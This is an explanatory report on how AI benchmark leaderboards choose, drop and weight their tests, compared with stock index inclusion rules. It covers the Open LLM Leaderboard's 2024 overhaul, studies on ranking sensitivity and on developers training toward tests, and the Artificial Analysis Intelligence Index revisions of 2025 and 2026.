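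Greenwood and Sammon measured the index effect here from just before rank day, well before FTSE Russell published any list. Companies that joined the Russell 2000 from outside the Russell indexes gained 2.2% more than the market in the 1990s, 8.3% in the 2000s and 3.1% in the 2010s. For the Russell 1000, the figures were 1.0%, 17.0% and 8.5%. Gains of more than 30% for both groups in 2000 raised the averages for that decade considerably.

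Greenwood and Sammon use the Russell results as further evidence that liquidity explains the decline in the price effect. Changes to the Russell indexes were already easy to predict in the 2000s, so better prediction is unlikely to explain the later decline. But neither decline is statistically significant, so this evidence is weak. Even measuring the effect from rank day misses buying in the preceding weeks, when the ranking could already be estimated well from share prices.

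Companies just above and just below the cutoff are almost the same size, which allows a cleaner comparison. Chang, Hong and Liskovich made this comparison in a 2015 study, which Vijh and Wang summarise. Companies that dropped from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000 did 5.0% better over the following month than companies that narrowly avoided the drop. Those that rose into the Russell 1000 did 5.4% worse than those that narrowly missed it.

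Moving to the Russell 2000, the index of smaller companies, raised a company's share price because a company just below the cutoff is one of the largest in that index and so receives a large share of the money that tracks it. Just above the cutoff, the same company would be one of the smallest in the Russell 1000. Companies near the cutoff so had a reason to prefer the lower rank, although the comparison does not show that any of them tried to get it.

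### New entry rules for very large listings

In 2026, several index providers made it possible to predict when a very large, newly listed company would join their indexes. Under a fast-entry rule that took effect on 1 May, Nasdaq ranks a new listing by market value on its seventh trading day. If the company would be among the 40 largest members of the Nasdaq-100 and meets the other criteria, it normally joins after its 15th trading day. Later that month, FTSE Russell adopted a rule that lets the largest new listings join its main indexes after five trading days instead of waiting for a quarterly review (Bloomberg, *SpaceX IPO Gets a Route for Faster FTSE Russell Index Inclusion*, 2026).

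S&P's refusal to change its rules for the S&P 500 could keep SpaceX out of the index for years. The index requires a profit, and BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX denied fast index entry by S&P 500* (2026) reported that the company lost $4.94 billion in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts at Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, did not expect an annual profit until 2027, which could delay entry until 2028.

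Later reporting strengthens the evidence that SpaceX asked for faster entry. In a June Reuters report, McGee, Krauskopf and Sen (2026) stated as fact that the company had sought this from major indexes, including the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, in the months before it went public. On 11 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to four index providers to ask whether lobbying by SpaceX or other large technology companies had led to the changes, and to request the providers' communications with these companies. Her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) relies on press reports for its account of the lobbying, so it adds no independent confirmation.

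It is still unclear whether the requests changed any rule. In its summary of the consultation, Nasdaq (2026) reported that asset managers and index fund managers mostly supported fast entry. Several individual investors opposed it in nearly identical submissions, warning that shares would have less time to reach a fair price and that funds might have to buy overvalued shares. Nasdaq didn't publish how many respondents took each side. FTSE Russell made a similar change even though it had no US stock exchange to attract the listing to, so an index provider could have had reasons for the change other than Nasdaq's apparent conflict of interest.

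Nasdaq also dropped the requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be available to the public, but it limited the index weight of companies with few public shares. It first proposed counting such a company at up to five times the value of its public shares, then lowered the limit to three times after the consultation. The lower limit reduces the number of shares that index funds have to buy.

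Faster entry doesn't remove the price effect. Joel Schneider of the investment firm Dimensional told McGee and colleagues about a study in the *Review of Asset Pricing Studies* of earlier fast-tracked listings. Shares in the fast-tracked companies outperformed those of other new listings by 5 percentage points up to the date they joined an index, then lost more than half of this gain within two weeks. One would expect this rise and partial reversal if traders bought ahead of index funds. However, Dimensional sells an alternative to index funds, and companies that qualify for fast entry may differ from other new listings in ways that affect their returns.

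The Nasdaq rule now applies to an AI developer. Anthropic went public in mid-November, and on 3 December Nasdaq announced that the company would join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). Traders therefore have more than two weeks' notice of when the funds will need the shares.

### Early preparation for a new benchmark

Predictable rules for adding tests would let AI developers prepare before a curator announced anything. If a curator promised to add the most widely used coding benchmark every January, developers could work out the likely choice in the autumn and start training for it. Leaving the choice to the curator's judgement would make this harder but not impossible. A committee chooses additions to the S&P 500 at its discretion, yet banks still draw up lists of likely additions. Similarly, when a suite's math test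 is saturated, developers can reasonably expect a harder one.

Developers also don't need to predict changes as precisely as traders do. A trader who buys the wrong company gains nothing when index funds buy the right one, but a model trained on command-line tasks may do better on whichever command-line benchmark the curator picks.

The stock market evidence also suggests caution in testing for this behaviour. In the earlier example with four tests, model A scored 50 on the new test when it joined the suite and 75 after its developer trained for it. If the developer had foreseen the change and trained A beforehand, A would have scored 75 from the first day. A researcher comparing scores immediately before and after the announcement would then see no jump, just as if no developer had prepared at all. To distinguish these cases, the researcher would need to run the new test on versions of the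 model from well before the announcement, and check whether its later gains carried over to a similar test that nobody expected the curator to add.

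## The Open LLM Leaderboard's replacement of its whole suite in 2024

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks on its Open LLM Leaderboard at once, whereas stock index providers usually replace a few members at a time. It also changed how it averaged the scores. Hugging Face published the results for thousands of models, so researchers could later measure how much the ranking depended on the choice of benchmarks and averaging method.

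### The first version and its problems

The leaderboard grew out of a failed attempt to reproduce other developers' results. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, many developers published scores without the code behind them, or used prompts and settings that suited their own models. The company therefore began testing models itself, using the same questions and software for each. The leaderboard opened in summer 2023 and quickly became the standard ranking for open models, as Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* recounts. More than 2 million people visited it in ten months. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again*, a draft of the 2024 announcement, that people submitted models partly to earn public recognition.

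By 2024, Hugging Face's suite had six benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and Winogrande. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Winogrande tests whether it can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

The curators reported that models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models also showed signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, because developers had trained them on instruction datasets containing material from these tests. Some of MMLU's answers were wrong. The GSM8K setup treated a colon as the end of a model's answer, which unfairly lowered the scores of models that wrote long explanations.

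Contamination could also spread by accident. Many of the highest-ranked entries were "merges", combinations of existing models made by hobbyists and small teams, sometimes in more than 20 steps. If one of the original models had trained on GSM8K or TruthfulQA material, the merge inherited the advantage, and its maker might not know. Fourrier and colleagues wrote that this had happened several times in the previous year. They also suspected that people who chose models to merge by their leaderboard scores were raising those scores without improving the models for real use, but said this needed more research. If they were right, this way of choosing models distorted the scores even where nobody had trained on the tests.

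### The six replacements

The table summarises the new suite and the main reasons that Fourrier and colleagues gave for each choice.

| Test | What it asks of a model | Main reasons for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge questions with ten choices instead of MMLU's four | Expert review; too new for much contamination |
| GPQA | Science questions at doctoral level | Expert review; restricted access to the questions |
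| MuSR | Long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | Too new for much contamination; tests reasoning over long texts |
| MATH, Level 5 | The hardest problems from high-school competitions | Wide use; tests advanced mathematics |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions, such as including a given keyword | Wide use; unambiguous scoring; agreement with human preferences |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Varied tasks in logic, arithmetic and language | Wide use; agreement with human preferences |

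The change was discretionary. The team ranked candidate tests by its criteria and kept as many as its computers could handle. This excluded well-known tests such as AGIEval and DROP, and any that needed another model as a judge. The team didn't publish the ranking or say how much each criterion counted, so an outsider could not have worked out which tests would be chosen.

Two of the criteria also conflict. A widely used test has a track record, but developers have had longer to train for it. MATH, IFEval and BBH were all public and popular before Hugging Face chose them, so some developers could have been well prepared without predicting the change.

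### A new way of averaging

The first version averaged raw scores. This favoured models that did well on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone earns points. In the second version, Hugging Face rescaled each score so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

The announcement illustrates the effect with two models and two tests, one with free answers and one with two choices per question. The first model scores 0 and 52, and the second scores 10 and 40, so the first leads on raw averages by 26 to 25. Random guessing would score about 50 on the two-choice test, so scores from 50 to 100 are rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The 52 becomes 4, and the 40, which is below chance, counts as 0. The second model now leads by 5 to 2. (The announcement gives slightly different figures for this step but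 the same winner.) The result depends on treating scores below chance as 0, because the formula alone would turn the 40 into −20 and leave the first model ahead.

As Hugging Face acknowledged, rescaling in effect changes the tests' weights. GPQA has four choices per question, so each raw point above chance becomes 1.33 normalised points, compared with 1.11 on MMLU-Pro and 1 on MATH. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA after rescaling, while the version without instruction training scored 19.67. This gap, equal to about 11 raw points, lowered the instruction-trained model's six-test average by 2.5 points relative to the other version, compared with 1.8 without rescaling.

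### How far models moved

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new ranking with an average of 43.02, followed by Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. Hugging Face described five of the new top ten, including these two, as relatively stable between the versions. But DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Challenging Human-Level Models* that some models rose or fell by as many as 59 places.

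A large fall could mean that a developer had trained for the old tests, but it could also have other causes. A few models that scored high on GSM8K got almost nothing on MATH Level 5, which is consistent with training for the old tests. But MATH is much harder, and a model could do well at school arithmetic without being able to solve competition problems. Format also affects scores. Hugging Face noticed that chat versions of models sometimes did considerably worse on MATH than the versions they came from, apparently because they wrote too much.

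Some models rose because the new suite corrected old mistakes. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored 0 on GSM8K because of the colon problem and now scored decently on MATH. The new suite also measured different abilities. It included IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, an ability none of the old tests focused on. IFEval's format favours chat models over models without instruction training.

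Saturation could also have added to the movement in rank. When many models have nearly the same average, a change of one point can move a model past dozens of others. A move of 59 places also means less in a list of 1,000 models than in a list of 100, but the report doesn't give the number of models compared.

Hugging Face changed the tests, the weights and the software together, so the changes in rank can't be attributed to any one of them. Replacing one test at a time would have helped to separate the causes. It would also have helped to give the models new questions in the format of an old test, because a model that had memorised the original questions would do worse on the new ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same extra training for a test, and their experiments are better evidence that preparation matters than the changes in rank are.

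The first new ranking provides even less evidence about whether developers respond when a suite's benchmarks change, because every model in it existed before the announcement. Any advantage from training must have come from earlier work on these tests or similar ones.

### The leaderboard's closure

Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* preserves about 7,260 results from the first version, but on a different scale from the second. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, keeps old tests and estimates their difficulty statistically. The leaderboard's second version lasted less than a year. In March 2025, burtenshaw described the leaderboard as "completed, retired, dead" in a post on Hugging Face's site. He or she welcomed the many specialised leaderboards that others had built, and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model.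 One reader replied that the leaderboard had only needed new tests every few months, and accused it, without evidence, of favouritism in its lists of best models.

Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

### Removing or reweighting a test

Researchers can use the archived scores to change the suite while keeping the models fixed, which the 2024 overhaul did not do. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) used the second version's results for 4,576 models and found that several of its tests largely repeated one another. BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96).

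Sha and Zhao summarised the overlap among all six tests by calculating their effective dimensionality. They split the variation in scores into uncorrelated components, squared each component's share of the total, and divided 1 by the sum of the squares. The result is 1 if a single component explains all the variation and 6 if six components explain equal shares. For the leaderboard's scores, the largest component explained 75.6% of the variation, and the effective dimensionality was 1.7. Sha and Zhao treat this measure as a quick check for redundancy, not a count of abilities.

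Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leading model to fourth place and moved 1,477 models, about a third of the total, by more than 100 ranks, even though MMLU-Pro had looked like the easiest test to drop because its removal changed the measure by less than 0.02. Still, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and the reported Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.946 means that only about 3% of all pairs of models swapped places. A move of 100 ranks is also only about 2% of the list, which contained many close variants of the same models.

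The leader's fall can be explained by a change in weights. With six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro together made up a third of the average. After the removal, BBH alone was a fifth, so the ability that both tests measure lost influence and the other four tests gained it. A curator who removes a redundant test to save money is therefore also deciding what should count most.

Sha and Zhao then kept all six tests and drew 10,000 sets of random weights. The winner changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models reached first place at least once. These were large changes to the weights. When every division of the total among six tests is equally likely, the heaviest test gets about 41% on average and the lightest about 3%. The winner changed in 12% of trials with weights closer to equal, typically within about five percentage points of the usual 17%, and in 63% of trials with much more uneven weights.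 The 12% figure is the best guide to the effect of a modest revision, and it is still high for a ranking that people use to name the best model.

When the researchers kept only some of the tests, the ranking also depended heavily on which ones they kept. The best set of four (IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro) nearly reproduced the full ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.943, while the worst gave 0.764. The researchers conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights, but their results don't establish this, because they measured the two effects differently and because removing a test is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

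### Averages and win rates

Curators also choose how to combine the scores. They can take the arithmetic mean of a model's scores across tasks, or they can use the mean win rate, which is the percentage of rival models that the model beats on each task, averaged across tasks. The mean win rate ignores how far apart the scores are.

Suppose three models compete on four tasks, and the developer of model X trains it on the first task until it gets everything right.

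| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, before training | 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 53 | 0% |
| X, after training | 100 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 73 | 25% |
| Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 100%, then 87.5% |
| Z | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 50%, then 37.5% |

Training on task 1 alone is enough to put X first by mean score, because its 80-point gain there outweighs its small deficits on the other three tasks. X still ranks last by mean win rate, because beating both rivals on task 1 counts the same whether the margin is one point or 30. X would have to train on three of the four tasks to rank first by win rate.

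In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard on the 24 tasks that make up BBH. For each of 4,507 models, they calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first. The median was 13 tasks when models were ranked by arithmetic mean and 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate. These figures concern first place on BBH alone, which was one of the leaderboard's six tests.

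The calculation is simple for the arithmetic mean. It multiplies the model's deficit in average score by the number of tasks, then adds up the largest possible gains until they cover the result. In the example, X trails Y by 17 points on average, or 68 points over four tasks, and the possible gain of 80 on task 1 covers that. The calculation is harder for mean win rate because the same set of tasks has to put the model ahead of every rival. Gordienko and colleagues proved that no known method can solve every such problem efficiently, but this gives curators little protection because standard software found exact answers for the real leaderboard.

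The study assumes, in the developer's favour, that training on a task always produces a perfect score, does not lower scores on other tasks and provokes no response from rivals. It also assumes that every task takes the same effort. The study is about training on the benchmark's own data. Training on similar problems would usually raise scores less, so a developer who avoided the test questions would probably have to prepare for more tasks.

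The medians also describe typical models, most of which are far from first place. Only 0.98% of the models (about 44) could reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer under the arithmetic mean, compared with 0.49% (about 22) under mean win rate. A third rule puts a model first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the tasks. Under this rule, only 0.33% could reach the top with five tasks or fewer, yet the median was only 12 tasks. The rule that is hardest for an average model to exploit by training on the tasks may therefore not be the hardest for a close competitor.

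The results for the arithmetic mean suggest a further problem with replacing saturated tests. When every leading model scores 95 on a test, training for it can add at most 5 points to a model's score on that test, compared with up to 80 on a new test where the models score 20. Harder tests make a leaderboard more informative, but if it averages scores, developers also have the most to gain from training for the newest tests. This incentive follows from the arithmetic, and neither study checked whether developers act on it.

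### Diverse suites and stable rankings

Mean win rate has its own weakness, because a model's score depends on which other models are in the list. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show this with three models and nine tasks. The first two models start tied at ten wins each. Adding a fourth model doesn't change the order of the original three on any task, but it raises the second model to 19 wins and the first to only 16 (the paper gives 17), because the second beats the new model on all nine tasks and the first on only six.

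Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, combined accuracy, speed and output length by averaging ranks, which orders models the same way as mean win rate. Adding a model reversed the order of existing ones in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. On the world history questions, for example, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, even though Llama 2 was the least accurate model.

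A rule that resists training on the tests may therefore be easier to manipulate by entering extra models. Stanford University's HELM leaderboards had used mean win rate, but a new one in 2025 used mean scores instead, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included.

The arithmetic mean avoids this problem, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores, but it is sensitive to how the tests are weighted. To measure this sensitivity, Zhang and Hardt considered what would happen if a curator replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. Replacing half the answers would roughly halve the gaps between models on that test without changing their order, much like halving the test's weight. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the combination of such changes across a suite that would disturb the overall ranking most.

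For the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, researchers found a mixture that moved one of the top 100 models about 85 places, or 86% of the maximum possible distance. When no test could lose more than half its answers, the largest move was still about 45 places. The researchers deliberately looked for these worst cases, and a curator acting in good faith would be unlikely to produce them.

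The researchers also measured how much the ranking of models differed between the tests in each suite, from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (unrelated rankings). The Open LLM Leaderboard scored 0.82. SuperGLUE, an older suite of more similar language tests, scored 0.13, and its largest possible move was 33% of the maximum distance. Among the seven suites they studied that average scores, those with greater differences between tests tended to have less stable overall rankings.

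Zhang and Hardt relate this trade-off to Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory that rules out a perfect way of combining rankings. The theorem covers only rules that use the order of models on each task, such as mean win rate. For averages, the trade-off is a pattern they observed in the suites they examined, though it has a simple explanation. If every test ranks the models in the same order, changing the weights can't alter the result, but the extra tests add little. If the tests rank the models differently, someone has to decide which abilities matter more.

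The 0.82 seems to conflict with Sha and Zhao's finding that the leaderboard's tests largely repeated one another, but the two studies examined different versions of the suite, and the choice of models also matters. Across all 4,576 models, those that did better on one test generally did better on the others, largely because the list ranged from very weak to very strong models. Zhang and Hardt looked only at the top 100, whose averages were much closer, so the models' strengths on particular tests had more effect on the ranking.

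Sha and Zhao found a similar pattern in the second version. Their measure of dimensionality was 1.4 for models in the upper middle of the ranking and 2.5 for the strongest group. Among 188 selected models, mostly well-known ones, those that did better on MATH tended to do worse on MuSR (a correlation of −0.64), although the correlation was positive across the full list. Replacing one of these tests with the other could easily change which strong model ranks first, though it would barely change which models look strong or weak overall.

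## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and its revisions in 2025 and 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives each AI model a single score out of 100. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and sells research about them, changed which benchmarks the index includes eight times between August 2025 and October 2026. Hugging Face, by comparison, overhauled its leaderboard once and closed it less than a year later. According to VentureBeat, developers and corporate buyers watch the index's rankings closely. Artificial Analysis publishes the index's weights and revision history, so outsiders can see much of what it decided and when, but less about its reasons.

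### How the company calculates the score

Version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, with each category worth 25%. A test counts as private in the table if Artificial Analysis or the test's maker withholds the tasks or the answers.

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | What it measures | Maker | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | Reports and spreadsheets for long business projects | Artificial Analysis | Yes |
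| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Workflows across simulated business apps | Zapier | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | Questions about long professional documents | Surge AI | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | Cognition | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | Command-line work | Stanford researchers, the Laude Institute and open-source contributors | No |
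| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | Scientific research on the command line | Stanford researchers and outside scientists | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | Research-level physics | The CritPt research team | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | Factual knowledge and avoiding wrong guesses | Artificial Analysis | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | Very hard academic questions | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | No |

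Several of these tests give little or no partial credit. An answer on GDP.pdf counts only if it meets every criterion, and a code change that fails any essential check on FrontierCode scores zero. Such strict scoring leaves a lot of room for improvement, which curators want in a new test.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, a number that rises when a model's work beats other models' work in head-to-head comparisons. The company converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1:

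score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

In October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating. Its rating of 1812 converts to 0.656, which contributes 9.8 of the 15 available points. Ratings can shift as new models join the comparisons, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model. The company also reserves the right to change the formula's two constants as models improve. Raschka, who shows the company's scores in an online gallery of models, warns readers not to reconstruct the official total from his category profile.

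Language models do much of the marking. For tests worth 45% of the index, the only AI judge is a small OpenAI model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna. On AA-Briefcase, the company uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family. The other tests leave less room for such bias because the judge checks each answer against a reference or a list of criteria. However, a change of judges in August 2026 showed that the choice of judge still matters.

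### Eight changes of members

The table combines the company's version history with its announcements. A percentage after a test's name is the test's weight when it was added to the index, where the company gave one. In "agentic" tasks, a model works through many steps using tools.

| Version and start date | Added | Removed | Category weights | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.1, 5 August 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | Test weights changed | – |
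| v2.2, 6 August 2025 | AA-LCR | – | Test weights changed | – |
| v3.0, 2 September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | – | Test weights changed | Agentic work |
| v4.0, January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 25% each for agents, coding, science and general | Closer to real-world use |
| v4.1, 16 June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%), τ³-Banking (14%) | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | Agents 34%, coding 24%, science 24%, general 18% | More agentic work; harder tasks; IFBench saturated |
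| v4.2, 4 September 2026 | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDP.pdf (10%) | GPQA Diamond | Agents 30%, coding 20%, science 20%, general 30% | Realism; less gaming; GPQA Diamond saturated |
| v4.3, 7 September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | No change | Harder coding; broader workflows; more private tests |
| v5.0, 27 October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%), CritPt v2 hard subset (10%) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and general | Real-world use; private majority |
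| v5.0.1, November 2026 | – | – | No change | More reliable grading of CritPt v2 |

The index had ten tests at the end of 2025, and by the end of October 2026 none of them remained in its original form. Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam were kept in newer editions. Artificial Analysis has continued to revise the index since then, and its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page already labels the index v5.0.2.

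Saturation is the company's clearest reason for removing a test. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench for saturation in June but gave no threshold, so nobody could have worked out the decision from published scores. A saturation index such as the one Akhtar and colleagues built could provide a threshold.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the removal of three other tests from the index, GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, without giving a reason for any of them. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in June, at 20%. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists SciCode as "under review", which may mean that the company has doubts about the test's quality.

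Removing a test from the index can also take away a score that developers advertise. The index dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench in January 2026, and VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing.

### Why scores from different versions don't compare

When Artificial Analysis releases a new version of the index, it recalculates the scores of existing models, but older articles keep the old scores. The July figures below come from the company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Claude Fable 5's score of 60 also appeared in the June announcement. The August figures for the two cheaper models come from Willison's *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*.

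| Model | v4.1, July | v4.1.1, August | v4.3, September | v5.0, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | – | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | – | 47 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 52 | 38 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | – | 53 | 36 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |

Between August and September, Claude Opus 5 lost 12 points on the index, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 17, although the models had not changed. Luna went from one point behind DeepSeek to two points ahead. Scores fell partly because the revision added GDP.pdf at a weight of 10%, and the best score on that test was 33.2%. Leading models had been earning most of the 6% weight given to GPQA Diamond, which was saturated.

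No single correction could convert one version's scores into another's. From v4.3 to v5.0, GPT-6 Astra rose by four points while GLM-5.3, an open-weights model, fell by at least ten, to 32. Claude Opus 5's score dropped from 63 in August to 51 by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, so comparing the older model's August score with the newer model's October score could make the newer model look worse. Alongside v5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale.

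A revision to the index can matter even when it keeps the same tests. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI judges on three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nearly as much as the three points that separated first place from third in July.

### Recalculating the October revision

The best open-weights model was three points behind the leader under v4.3 and 12 points behind under v5.0. Artificial Analysis published enough component scores to trace most of the new gap to individual tests. Its figures cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They don't include Kimi's FrontierCode score, which *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) gives as 25.5%. Each test's contribution to the index is its score multiplied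 by its weight.

| Test and weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, 15% | 46% → 6.9 | 42% → 6.3 | 25.5% → 3.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, 15% | 59% → 8.9 | 63% → 9.5 | 34% → 5.1 |
| HLE-Diamond, 10% | 68% → 6.8 | 64% → 6.4 | 37% → 3.7 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset, 10% | 61% → 6.1 | 72% → 7.2 | 45% → 4.5 |
| Points from these four tests | 28.7 | 29.4 | 17.1 |
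| Published total | 58 | 57 | 46 |
| Points from the other five tests | 29.3 | 27.6 | 28.9 |

The four tests that joined in October account for about 11.5 of the 12 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the other half of the index, the two models are practically level. Rounding in the published figures means that Claude's lead there could be anything from about −1 to 2 points. (Astra's physics score is for a lower effort setting than its total, so its last figure is less certain.)

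The new tests put more weight on science and on code that a maintainer would accept, and Kimi may be weaker at both. The gap therefore doesn't show that the old suite scored Kimi too high or that the new one is unfair to it. The move to private tests can't explain most of the gap, because 6.9 of the 11.5 points come from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are public. CritPt's answers were already private before October, so only FrontierCode, which accounts for 3.1 points, added to the private share.

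The ranking of the top models is also sensitive to the weights. If the company had left out FrontierCode and given its 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained about 2 points and GPT-6 Astra about 3.2, which would roughly erase Claude's one-point lead.

The company also widened the gaps between leading models' scores when it shortened CritPt. It dropped 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. The difference in the number of problems solved by any two of those models stays the same, but the company now divides it by 40 instead of 70, so a gap of 4 percentage points becomes one of 7.

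The October revision also increased the reward for spending more computing power on each task. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings doubled, from 10 points under v4.3 to 20. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. A developer can therefore rise many places in the ranking by offering a more expensive setting, without training a new model.

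### The timing of the September revisions

Artificial Analysis also chooses when to change the index. When it announced v4.2 on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through recent major launches. It went ahead because models were improving so quickly that it wanted the index to stay relevant. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* shows that it had published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the day before the announcement, and its evaluations of new models from Meta and Google the day before that. It released v4.3 on 7 September, three days after v4.2.

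If the company holds back changes when several developers release models within a few weeks, buyers can compare those models on the same tests, and no developer can complain that the suite changed between its launch and a rival's. But the company has to decide which launches are major and when the stable period ends, and those decisions can affect who leads in a particular week. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first under v4.2, with GPT-6 Astra second. Artificial Analysis reported that both scored 53 under v4.3, which replaced tests carrying 15% of the weight.

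Astra led by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the new tests, and that gap was worth 0.7 points in the index. The result is not evidence that the company picked the test to help OpenAI. The test was the newest edition of one already in the suite and kept the same weight, so an outsider might well have predicted its inclusion. But nobody could have predicted from published rules that it would arrive three days after another revision.

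Artificial Analysis gave no public notice of new tests before adding them. It said v4.2 took effect immediately, and its changelog gives the same date for the v4.3 announcement and the new methodology. The October announcement also came with scores already calculated. In September the company had promised more interim releases and a larger private share in v5, but didn't name the tests. S&P and FTSE Russell, by comparison, name new index members days or weeks ahead.

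Short notice leaves developers no time to train for an announced test, but it also prevents outsiders from pointing out a flaw before it affects the ranking. The announcements don't describe any public consultation of the kind IOSCO recommends for financial benchmarks.

However, many of the tests were public before Artificial Analysis added them to the index, so developers could have prepared for them without advance notice. The papers that the methodology links for AutomationBench and GDP.pdf appeared in April and July 2026, respectively, and both tests entered the index in September. GDPval's paper appeared in October 2025, three months before GDPval-AA entered the index.

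Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0 to the index on 27 October, the day Cognition released it, with a 15% weight, equal to the largest in the suite. Even Nasdaq's fast-entry rule makes a company wait 15 trading days. The comparison is a little harsh, because FrontierCode's first version came out in June and Artificial Analysis had also run version 1.1. Still, other researchers had no chance to examine results from the new edition before it counted toward the ranking. Artificial Analysis must have had access to the tasks before their release to publish scores that day. It did not say in its announcement whether Cognition knew in advance that the test would be included or how much it would count.

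Artificial Analysis sets out four principles in its methodology: testing all models under the same conditions, not penalising valid answers for their form, giving instructions without worked examples, and disclosing the method. These principles cover how the company runs tests, not how it chooses them. Its announcements give general aims for that choice, such as realism and difficulty, but no formula for ranking candidates. Changes to which tests are included in the index are therefore discretionary by the standard used for stock indexes.

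### The growing private share

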